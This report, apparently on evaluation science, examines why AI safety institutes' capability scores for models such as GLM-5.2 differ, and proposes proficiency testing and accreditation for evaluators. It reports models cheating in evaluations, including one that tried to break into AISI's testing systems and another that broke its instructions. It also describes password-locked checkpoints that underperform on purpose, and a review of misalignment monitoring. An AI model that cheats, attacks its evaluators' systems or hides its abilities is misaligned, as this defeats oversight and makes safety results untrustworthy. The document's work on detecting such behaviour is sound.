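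Test results for open-weight models depend heavily on how a body runs the weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It chose a compressed version that stores the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. To check that neither the compression nor a set-up error had damaged the model, CAISI reran two public benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), and reproduced Z.ai's scores.

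This check takes little effort, and more bodies could adopt it. A body that has matched the developer's score on one test can report a lower score on another with less worry that it has run the model incorrectly. The check wouldn't catch every fault. The five models in CAISI's comparison all scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA-Diamond, so a fault that appeared only in long agent tasks might not affect that score.

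### Different tasks, and different ways of combining them

Even the order of the leading models can depend on the tasks. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. CAISI found the same order on its own capture-the-flag benchmark, with 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws, CAISI found the reverse order, with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. The first two differences are small enough to be chance, but the ExploitBench difference is too large.

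Tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards show how much results can depend on the choice of task. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the model offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the model refused most of a set of malicious hacking requests, but CAISI had written those requests to make their harmful purpose obvious. When CAISI had the model develop exploits as an agent, without an obvious harmful purpose, it never refused.

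The same problem is harder to see in estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Several bodies have given this lag in months, so their results look like repeated measurements of one quantity.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. The two figures come from different kinds of task, so the range is not a margin of error. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did worse on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, which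 was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so its lag on that network was at least seven months.

CAISI's report of the same month found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which also implies a lag of about four months. The two institutes matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model using largely different tasks. This is the closest agreement between separate government tests of one model's hacking ability, although the institutes often work together and both use AISI's Inspect software. Both findings compare one model with another. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. A finding that one model is about as capable as another may therefore hold under a different token budget, even when the new budget changes both models' scores.

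CAISI combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its spring 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives expected success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

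The formula places every task, from mathematics to hacking, on a single scale of difficulty. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of advanced school mathematics (97% to 92%) and much lower on capture-the-flag hacking tasks (32% to 46%, with the 32% estimated from a subset of tasks). CAISI weighted five subject areas equally. A body that gave mathematics more weight would have found a smaller gap from the same results.

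With those weights, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published results put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about two months behind. Most of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's report left out three on which CAISI found the model clearly weaker than Opus 4.6: the capture-the-flag set, an abstract reasoning test (46% against 63%) and PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between languages (44% against 60%). CAISI committed to its suite before testing, so it couldn't have picked tests for their results. A suite fixed in advance can still suit some models better than others, but DeepSeek had much more freedom to choose which benchmarks to report.

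Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months, published in October 2026, compares GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's hacking index with the scores of earlier closed models. It concerns a newer open-weight model than AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, and a frontier that had moved sharply in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Because the two estimates measure different things, their overlap is not evidence that the two bodies would agree if they tested the same model in the same week.

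AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newest estimate, found that the lag had "broadly held". Claude Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months, depending on which release date is used.

| Body and date | Open-weight model | What the body compared | Lag behind closed models |
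|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas, equally weighted | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General capability index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks, combined | About 4 months, from release dates |
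| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All benchmarks, combined | About 6 months, from release dates |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, late 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | 4 to 5 months, from release dates |

The two bodies that estimated how far open-weight models lag the frontier, both overall and in hacking, found opposite patterns. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 imply that the lag was smaller in hacking than overall, while Epoch AI's figures imply that it was larger. The difference might reflect a real change between spring and autumn, or it might come from the different models and indices the bodies used. Finding out would require running both bodies' tests on the same models.

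The lag in months is also a coarse measure, because it is calculated by matching an open-weight model to a closed one, and developers release leading models only every few months. If GLM-5.2 had scored a few points lower on AISI's short tasks, its nearest match might have been Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, which would have added about three months to the lag.

### Runs in which the model broke the rules

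A model can reach the right answer by forbidden means, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software instead of the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model AISI had checked for such behaviour sometimes attempted it. Each testing body has to decide how to score those runs.

Suppose three bodies score the same logs of a model's 100 attempts at a task. The model solves the task as intended in 40 attempts, finds the flag by cheating in 20 and fails in 40. The first body counts every flag and reports a success rate of 60%. The second discards the cheating attempts and reports 40 successes in 80 attempts, or 50%. The third counts the cheating attempts as failures and reports 40%.

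Each rule depends on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as successes assumes it would have solved all 20, and counting them as failures assumes it would have solved none. Throwing them out assumes it would have succeeded as often as in its other attempts, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they get stuck. The success rate without cheating must be between 40% and 60%, and a body could publish both limits.

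Bodies with the same rule can still get different results if one of them catches more cheating. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. For its study of cheating, AISI also used a language model to search the records of runs, and it treats the rates it found as minimums. If a second body in the example noticed only 10 of the 20 cheating runs and scored those as failures, it would report 50%, while a body that caught all 20 would report 40%. Asking the models about their cheating helps little, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

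The rules for hacking tests can be contentious, because the model is supposed to break into something and cheats only if it breaks into the wrong system. In one AISI test, a setup error made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and this set off a security alert. The model would score zero on the task under any of the rules above, but a regulator worried about hacking might care more about the attempted break-in than about the score.

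Other testers have had the same problem. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and cites this as an example of how the extra checking can delay results or, at worst, invalidate them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions on the way to correct answers. Those violations occurred in evaluations separate from the 13 multi-stage attacks, so they don't by themselves cast doubt on the three attacks that GLM-5.3 completed.

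Testers also have to decide how to handle refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled code), and AISI repeated the task until the model complied. A body that scored each refusal as a failure would have reported that the model was less capable.

### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

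The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outside tester's is on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI had also tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. These plausible causes are all described above, but no public test has measured how much each contributed to the gap.

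Recent pairs of scores on one benchmark are closer. On ExploitBench, KrASIA gives Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 as 24.4%, and CAISI measured 21.4 ± 0.9%. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, tuned its scaffold to closely resemble the official one and allowed 300 messages per task. If the ± is a standard error and Z.ai's measurement was equally precise, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. CAISI did not explain the gap because Z.ai had not reported any hacking results when CAISI wrote its assessment. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, later in July, gave GLM-5.2 24%, so CAISI published two different figures for the same model within a month. The second figure may match Z.ai's because two separate runs agreed, or because both bodies used the same published result.

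For coding, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, the two were much closer, at 75.3% and 79%. One possible reason for the difference is that public problems, or close copies, end up in training data, which would raise scores on SWE-Bench Verified but not on a private test. PortBench also requires different skills, so this comparison can't show that GLM-5.2 had seen the public problems.

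Outside tests have supported some developers' claims. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result for V4 Pro and Z.ai's two results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and Japan's institute also found that capability had more than doubled between the two models.

These pairs are few and far from a random sample. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and outsiders choose which claims to check and have reason to pick those that look too good. Most of the recent pairs also involve Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download and test those. CAISI, which produced most of the outside scores, belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI and so has an interest in the results. Nobody can calculate from these cases how often developers overstate their results. They provide the least evidence about the most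 dangerous capabilities, because both sides tend to keep those tasks private and an outsider often can't run the developer's test.

### The same conclusion on different grounds

Bodies can also disagree about what the same results support. METR's objections to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report were of this kind, and another METR review, published in October 2026, separates the conclusion from the reasoning even more clearly.

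That review covered the part of a later Anthropic risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model doing important work pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

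A register that recorded only conclusions would list Anthropic and METR as agreeing, but their agreement may not last. The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm weakens with every more capable model, whereas effective safeguards might protect against the next model too. Anthropic and METR could therefore apply the same reasoning to a stronger model a few months later and reach opposite conclusions.

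The two also had evidence that the public did not. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A third body that read only the published report might have reasoned correctly and still been more reassured than METR.

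## How an interlaboratory comparison would measure the disagreement

When bodies test the same model separately, each chooses its own tasks, budget and copy of the model, so several causes contribute to the differences between their scores. Laboratories in other fields separate these causes by organising an interlaboratory comparison. As IUPAC describes it, a coordinator plans the exercise, obtains and checks the items, and sends them to the participants with instructions. The participants test the items and report their results, which the coordinator evaluates before giving feedback.

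An interlaboratory comparison can test a method or the laboratories that use it. Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, explains the difference in its leaflet *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2026). In a method performance study, every participant follows the same procedure, and the scatter in their results shows how well the procedure performs across laboratories. In proficiency testing, the coordinator judges each participant's routine work against criteria set in advance. ASTM, an American standards organisation, runs both. Carson (2023) counts about 250 active method studies, which are voluntary and free to join, alongside a proficiency programme that charges fees. For AI, a method study would show how much disagreement to expect between competent bodies, and proficiency testing would show which bodies fall outside that range.

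### The laboratory effect and the run-to-run error

The usual statistical model comes from ISO 5725, a series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It treats each result y as a sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the general mean, the average that laboratories get when they apply this method to this item. B is the laboratory effect, which is how far one laboratory's results are consistently high or low. A parsing bug that lowers an institute's score by six points in every run contributes to B. The within-laboratory error, e, changes from run to run, for example when an agent solves a task in one attempt and fails it in the next.

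If the two are independent, their variances add up. Writing σ_L² for the variance of the laboratory effect and σ_r² for the variance within a laboratory, the reproducibility variance is

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Its square root, σ_R, is the standard deviation of single results from different laboratories. The difference between two such results has a standard deviation of √2 × σ_R. If these differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so two laboratories' results should differ by more than 2.8 × σ_R (1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.8) only about one time in twenty. Metrologists call 2.8 × σ_R the reproducibility limit.

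Suppose that on some hacking test the standard deviation between bodies, σ_L, is 4 percentage points and the standard deviation between one body's repeated runs, σ_r, is 6. Then σ_R is √(16 + 36), or about 7.2, and the reproducibility limit is about 20 points. If each body averages ten runs, only the variance between runs shrinks, so the combined standard deviation falls to √(16 + 3.6), or about 4.4, and the limit to about 12 points. With a hundred runs the limit is still above 11. If a law set its threshold at 30% and one body reported 38%, another competent body could report 29%, however many runs each averaged.

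Separating a laboratory's bias (B) from random error (e) takes at least two results from each laboratory. ISO 13528 (ISO, 2015), a standard on the statistics of proficiency testing that has since been revised, leaves B out of its basic model because a single result can't show whether a deviation comes from bias or random error. Most published comparisons of AI testing bodies give one score per body and little information about repeat runs.

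The Singaporean and Korean tests of office agents are an exception, since each score is based on 52 to 60 runs. Across the six pairs of scores, the pooled standard deviation between the institutes is about 7 points. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce about 5.6, which leaves a laboratory effect of about 4 points (√(7.0² − 5.6²)). But without the one pair that differed by 23 points, the estimated laboratory effect is zero, because the other five pairs agree more closely than chance would predict.

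### Scores for individual participants

The commonest measure of one participant's performance is the z score:

z = (x − x_pt) / σ_pt

A participant's z score is (x − x_pt)/σ_pt, where x is its result, x_pt is the assigned value and σ_pt is the "standard deviation for proficiency assessment". The organiser chooses σ_pt to represent the spread it would accept among competent participants. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. In either direction, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a score of 3 or more is a signal for corrective action. If a competent laboratory's results follow a normal distribution centred on x_pt with that spread, about 5% of its scores will fall outside ±2 and about 0.3% outside ±3.

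An organiser can derive σ_pt from how the results will be used. If a regulator can tolerate an error of at most 3 percentage points, the organiser divides that by the action limit of 3 and sets σ_pt at 1 percentage point.

The z score ignores what a participant says about its own uncertainty. The E_n number takes that into account:

E_n = (x − x_ref) / √(U_x² + U_ref²)

Here x_ref is the assigned value from a reference laboratory, and the two U terms are expanded uncertainties, each usually twice the standard uncertainty. A result passes if E_n lies between −1 and 1. A laboratory can pass by claiming a very large uncertainty, so ISO treats a passing score as successful performance only if the stated uncertainties are valid and the error is small enough for the laboratory's customers.

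The zeta score has the same form as E_n but uses standard uncertainties and the cut-offs of 2 and 3. Comparing it with the z score helps to diagnose a poor result. A participant with large z scores and small zeta scores knows how uncertain its results are, but the results are too rough for the scheme. A body that ran a two-day automated test and reported a suitably wide range could get these scores. If both scores are large, the participant has overlooked an important source of error.

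### The 2024 pilot as a worked example

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the three institutes' scores from the 2024 pilot. The scores can illustrate how these statistics work, but three laboratories are too few to use them for anything else.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 3.4 |
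| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 4.7 |

The three institutes' first GSM8K scores have a mean of 93.7 and differ from it by −3.8, 1.1 and 2.7 points. The squares of these differences add up to 22.9. Dividing by two (one less than the number of institutes) gives a variance of 11.5, and so a standard deviation of 3.4. Debugging one institute's set-up reduced the variance to 0.8, a drop of more than 90%.

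These estimates are very imprecise. If the results were normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.9 from three laboratories would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.5.

On SQuAD2.0, the standard deviation of 4.7 is more than ten times the uncertainties that the UK and the US attached to their scores. The institutes used different prompts on purpose, so this figure doesn't measure the reproducibility of a single method. But it does show that a small uncertainty on one body's score may be a poor guide to other bodies' results. The US reported 82.7 ± 0.3, while the UK got 73.3 from the same model and benchmark.

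The pilot also shows why organisers shouldn't derive σ_pt from a handful of participants. A fault in the set-up lowered Singapore's first GSM8K score by six points, yet with the standard deviation of 3.4 its z score is −1.1, which is acceptable, because the faulty score itself inflates the standard deviation. When three participants supply both the mean and the standard deviation, no z score can exceed 1.15 in either direction, so none of them can receive a warning. If the organisers had fixed σ_pt at 1 beforehand and used an assigned value of 95.8 (the mean after debugging), Singapore's first score would have had a z score of −5.9.

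With the US score as the reference, the UK's score differs by 1.6 points. If the ± values are expanded uncertainties, E_n is 1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 2.0 in size, which is clearly over the limit of 1. If they are standard errors, both must be doubled first, and E_n comes to about 1.0, so close to the limit that rounding in the published figures could put it on either side. Because the institutes didn't define the ±, readers can't tell from the published table whether the two scores disagree.

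Judging by their size, the ± values are probably standard errors, which describe how much a score might change with a different sample of problems. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, which gives a standard error of 0.6 points for a score of 94.8% and 0.5 for 96.4%. But if both institutes used the whole set, they had the same problems, and that source of variation largely cancels out when one compares their scores. The more relevant uncertainty is how much each institute's score changes when it reruns the same problems, which the pilot's table doesn't give. If that uncertainty is very small, the difference of 1.6 points (about 21 problems) is stronger evidence of a laboratory effect than either E_n value suggests. An organised scheme would have to tell participants which uncertainty to report.

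### The test item

Two standards would govern a proficiency scheme for capability evaluators. ISO/IEC 17043 sets competence and impartiality requirements for the organisation running the scheme, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. ISO's definition of a test item includes a "data set or other information", so a model's weights would qualify.

A frozen open-weight checkpoint is the obvious choice. In other fields, organisers worry that one bottle of soil or blood serum differs slightly from the next. ISO's model of the assigned value has separate error terms for differences between items, damage in transport and change during the exercise:

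x_pt = x_char + δ_hom + δ_trans + δ_stab

The first term on the right, x_char, is the value the organiser measured or calculated, and the δ terms are the three errors. For a file of weights, all three can be zero, because every participant can use a checksum to confirm that its copy is identical to the organiser's.

Participants' copies of the model can still behave differently if they compress the weights or run them with different settings. The organiser could specify a format and supply a short benchmark with a known score to check each set-up, much as CAISI confirmed its set-up of GLM-5.2 by reproducing the developer's results. The test environment also needs to stay fixed, because websites and download servers change, and an agent that depends on them may face a harder test in May than in March.

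Because the checkpoint is permanent, an organiser could send it out again two years later. Any rise in its scores would come from the evaluators, such as from better scaffolds or larger budgets. Closed models are much less suitable. A developer could keep a fixed version online, but participants would have to trust that it stayed the same, and the developer could see their prompts.

The organiser also has to decide how much of the work to test. It could run separate exercises on marking, on running a test and on reaching a conclusion.

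| What the organiser sends | What participants return | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of finished runs | A mark for each run | Grading, and noticing when a model cheated |
| A checkpoint and a set of tasks | A score with its uncertainty | Running the model and eliciting its abilities |
| A checkpoint and a question | A capability finding | Everything, including the choice of tasks |

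Marking would be a good first exercise because it is the cheapest and the Network's joint tests found large disagreements there. The transcripts could include runs in which the organiser knows that the model cheated. ISO 13528 also covers results that are categories instead of numbers, so an organiser could assess a yes-or-no finding, but would have to define "can" in the question.

The pilot's teams debugged their code together. In a proficiency scheme, participants could do so only after everyone had submitted a score, because the IUPAC Gold Book's *proficiency testing* entry specifies that participants work unsupervised.

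### Finding the assigned value

ISO describes five ways to set the assigned value. The organiser can prepare the item so that its value is known, or use a certified reference material, one laboratory's measurement, a consensus of expert laboratories, or a consensus of the participants.

Using the participants' consensus as the assigned value requires no extra measurements, but it works badly for small groups. ISO estimates the standard uncertainty of the consensus as 1.25 × s* / √p, where s* is a robust standard deviation of the results (one that a few extreme scores can't distort) and p is the number of participants. This uncertainty is negligible if it is less than 0.3 × σ_pt. If σ_pt equals the participants' own spread, meeting that limit takes at least 18 participants. The Network has ten members, so an organiser would have to bring in contracted evaluators and developers. A smaller scheme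 could add the uncertainty of the assigned value to the denominator of the z score, but that makes poor results harder to detect. ISO passes on advice that small schemes should use a reliable independent measurement instead of a consensus.

Participants can also share a mistake. ISO warns that a consensus may contain a bias from "general use of faulty methodology", and that its stated uncertainty won't reflect that bias. For example, if most participants use too small a token budget, the one body with an adequate budget will look like the outlier.

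A single well-funded institute could supply the assigned value by measuring the checkpoint with a very large budget. This would be practical, but it would make that institute's method correct by definition, which rival bodies and developers might not accept.

The organiser can avoid that dispute by preparing an item with a known value. For example, the organiser could train a checkpoint to write programs in an invented language, then train it to do so badly unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser can then use the password to measure the model's full ability. If the model solves 80% of the tasks with the password, a participant who reports 30% has missed most of that ability. Because the language is invented, the organiser also doesn't have to distribute a model with a new dangerous skill.

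Planted abilities may not resemble natural ones. Real models often underperform because they lack a tool or run out of tokens, and a team good at getting round a password may be poor at building scaffolds. An organiser could vary the obstacle, for example by planting a skill that appears only after many steps. The organiser would still need evidence that bodies which do well on planted abilities also do well on ordinary models.

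Tasks with a known correct score of zero are easier to arrange. The organiser can include a few capture-the-flag tasks in which the flag doesn't exist or can't be reached. Any success a participant reports on these tasks must come from cheating by the model or an error in marking.

### Blind items, secrecy and cost

Participants who know they are being assessed may take more care than usual. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest hiding proficiency tests in evaluators' routine work where feasible. A medical laboratory handles so many samples that an extra one goes unnoticed. An AI testing body examines far fewer models, usually by arrangement with a known developer, so the organiser would need a developer willing to present the test checkpoint as its own unreleased model. Testing it could waste weeks of a government institute's time. Hiding prepared transcripts among those that staff already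 review would be much easier.

Task secrecy is a smaller problem for a frozen checkpoint than for new models, because the model can't have trained on the tasks if the organiser writes them after the weights are fixed. Each round would still need new tasks, since participants could tune their scaffolds to the old ones and an agent with internet access could find published answers.

In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, volunteers submit models to a closed test environment and never see the data. The programme assesses models, initially on image analysis, but a proficiency organiser could test evaluators in the same way by having them submit their scaffolds, which would keep the tasks secret. However, the exercise would not reveal faults in the participants' own machines, which were a serious problem in the Network's 2025 hacking tests.

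For biological weapons, an organiser would probably have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Success on those tasks would be weaker evidence of competence in the dangerous area.

Computing costs look manageable. A full set of AISI's 50-million-token runs would cost each participant about $9,600, so eighteen participants would spend about $173,000 per round. Staff time would probably cost more. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that third-party evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A proficiency scheme could help answer that by measuring how much accuracy the cheaper versions lose.

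How often to run a comparison depends on how quickly the testing bodies' competence goes out of date. Because newer models make better use of large budgets, a body that did well with an 18-month-old checkpoint may be unprepared for the current generation. Running a marking exercise every quarter and a full agent test once or twice a year seems a reasonable starting point. ISO advises organisers to plot the spread of results from round to round and to investigate if it reaches twice what they expected.

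### Why the average may be the wrong target

Proficiency testing treats results equally far above and below the assigned value as equally wrong. This makes sense for measuring lead in drinking water, but less for a capability test that seeks the best a model can do. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the tester used a poor prompt or stopped too early. Weak elicitation therefore biases scores downwards, and the body with the score furthest above the average may have the most accurate result.

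An interlaboratory comparison could penalise an institute for better elicitation. Suppose an organiser had scored the pilot's SQuAD2.0 results using the median of 77.5 as the assigned value and a σ_pt of 2. The UK would have a z score of −2.1 and the US, with its tuned prompt, 2.6. Both would receive a warning, and the US would have the worse score even though it got the most out of the model. If the US institute's accreditation depended on such scores, the easiest way to improve them would be to put less effort into elicitation.

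This is a serious objection to the ordinary z score, but it doesn't rule out proficiency testing, because ISO 13528 already allows for lopsided results. Under the standard, organisers should check that results are roughly symmetric and use other methods if they aren't, and they may set separate upper and lower limits. In the standard's example, a water sample contains 4.0 micrograms per litre of a regulated substance, and a laboratory that reported none would pass under the usual calculation. The organiser therefore also fails any result below 10% of the known amount.

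A capability scheme could go further and penalise only scores below the assigned value, which would be the highest score the organiser could confirm. This would catch underestimates, the error that matters most when a tester has reasons to want a low score, as a developer facing a legal threshold might. Participants could also report that the model solves "at least 40%" of the tasks, which describes what a capability test shows better than a plain 40% does. ISO has provisions for such results because chemists often report that a quantity lies above or below a limit.

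Overtuned prompts, undetected cheating or generous marking can also make a score too high. Luck tends to inflate the highest of many scores as well. If twenty equally skilled bodies each had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would on average be almost 4 points too high. The organiser would therefore have to check the leading participant's transcripts and rerun its scaffold on tasks nobody had seen.

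One-sided scoring could also let a body with a larger token budget outscore one with a better scaffold. Asking every participant to report its score at the same two or three token budgets would separate the effect of skill from the effect of using more tokens.

Another reply is to define the quantity by the procedure, for example as the success rate with a named scaffold, prompt and token limit. ISO gives the comparable example of toxic metals leaching out of soil, where the amount depends on the extraction method and nobody expects different standard methods to give matching results. Under this definition there is no hidden maximum to find, so a score above the assigned value is as much an error as one below it, and the ordinary z score works. But the result applies only to that procedure, and a law concerned with what a determined attacker could do with the model might need the maximum.

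The choice between these approaches should depend on the purpose of the test. The Network's members agreed that evaluations should estimate performance realistically. According to UK AISI's summary, this might mean testing the best case, depending on the objective. If a regulator wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use, overestimates and underestimates are both errors. The Network's guidance also recommends that evaluators always mark outputs in a comparable way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance.

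A scheme could follow the same division by testing each checkpoint twice. Participants would first use a fixed procedure and be penalized for scores that were too high or too low. They would then elicit the model however they liked and be penalized only for scores that were too low. The difference between a body's two scores would show how much its own elicitation added. Planted abilities would be most useful in the second test, where participants' scores are least reliable for establishing the correct answer.

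### Proposals and partial substitutes

Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency testing for AI evaluators, run by accredited providers in line with the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 17043. They model their proposal on forensic science and focus mainly on the skills of individual evaluators, who would need up-to-date certification for their employer to be designated. They offer no statistical design, and wrote in late 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators existed.

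The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, with money from an opt-in industry fee. Such a body would be well placed to run a proficiency scheme because it would control the assignments, so it could disguise a prepared checkpoint as a routine assignment more easily than an outside organiser could.

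Other initiatives would reveal disagreement without organising a comparison. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each leading developer to admit several evaluation organisations and to let them share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from the company's own. Unlike an open-weight scheme, this would produce evidence about unreleased models. But under the letter's plan the organisations would be spread across different areas of risk, so two of them might seldom test the same thing.

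*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that collects published scores and flags large differences. For MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, the system gathered 5,079 results on 401 models from eight organisations. It flagged six models whose scores differed between sources by more than a set threshold, and eleven cases in which the same model had clearly different scores under different test set-ups. Only 104 of the results, about 2%, came with the minimum information needed to reproduce them. For the rest, a reader who noticed a disagreement would lack the details needed to investigate it.

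## What ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation checks, and how AI capability tests fit it

Interlaboratory comparisons can show that one laboratory's result is far from the others', but they cover only a few results a year. Accreditation examines how a laboratory does its routine work. The main standard, ISO/IEC 17025, sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of testing and calibration laboratories, and an accreditation body sends assessors to check whether a laboratory meets them.

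Suppose a contracted evaluator wants accreditation for one test, similar to AISI's "The Last Ones". The evaluator gives an AI agent a way into a simulated company network and allows it ten attempts of 50 million tokens each. It reports how many attempts ended with the agent in full control of the network. The evaluator built both the network and the agent's scaffold.

### From application to suspension

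A laboratory applies to be accredited for a defined scope, which lists its test methods and the items it tests with them. The evaluator's scope might list "success rate of language-model agents in a simulated network attack, in-house method, version 3". A test of biological knowledge would need its own entry, because the evaluator couldn't get accreditation for "AI safety testing" in general. In Korea, KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories* describes accredited reports as those a laboratory issues within its accredited scope.

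ANAB, an American accreditation body, lists its steps in *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing Laboratory Accreditation*. The laboratory applies, submits its documents for review and can ask for a preliminary assessment. In the full assessment, assessors typically interview staff, trace old reports back through the records and watch tests in progress. The laboratory corrects any faults, and ANAB then decides whether to accredit it. Ten long attempts at the network test could take days, so assessors would probably watch the evaluator set up one attempt and read the logs of the rest.

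Checks continue after the laboratory has its certificate. A certificate from another American accreditor, IAS (2026), is valid for four years, "subject to periodic assessments and satisfactory closure of findings". ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, allows accreditation cycles of up to five years and requires an on-site assessment at least every two years.

A laboratory that no longer meets the requirements can lose accreditation for some or all of its scope, but some suspensions are voluntary. KOLAS's *Suspension and withdrawal* list had 19 entries in 2026, and several were voluntary six-month suspensions, including one that covered every accredited test at a food safety centre.

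### Who accredits the accreditors

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. A body that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members accept each other's accreditations as equivalent. The Asia-Pacific cooperation of accreditation bodies divides this recognition into levels (APAC, 2025). The first level is ISO/IEC 17011, which applies to every accreditation body. The second is an activity, such as testing or calibration, and the third is the standard for that activity, such as ISO/IEC 17025. Recognition for laboratory testing therefore doesn't extend to other activities, such as product certification.

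The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certification, managed these arrangements until the end of 2025. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both on 1 January 2026 (ANAB, *Global Accreditation Cooperation*). According to IAF (2026), one arrangement will cover everything the two old ones did. Existing accreditations carry over, and UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

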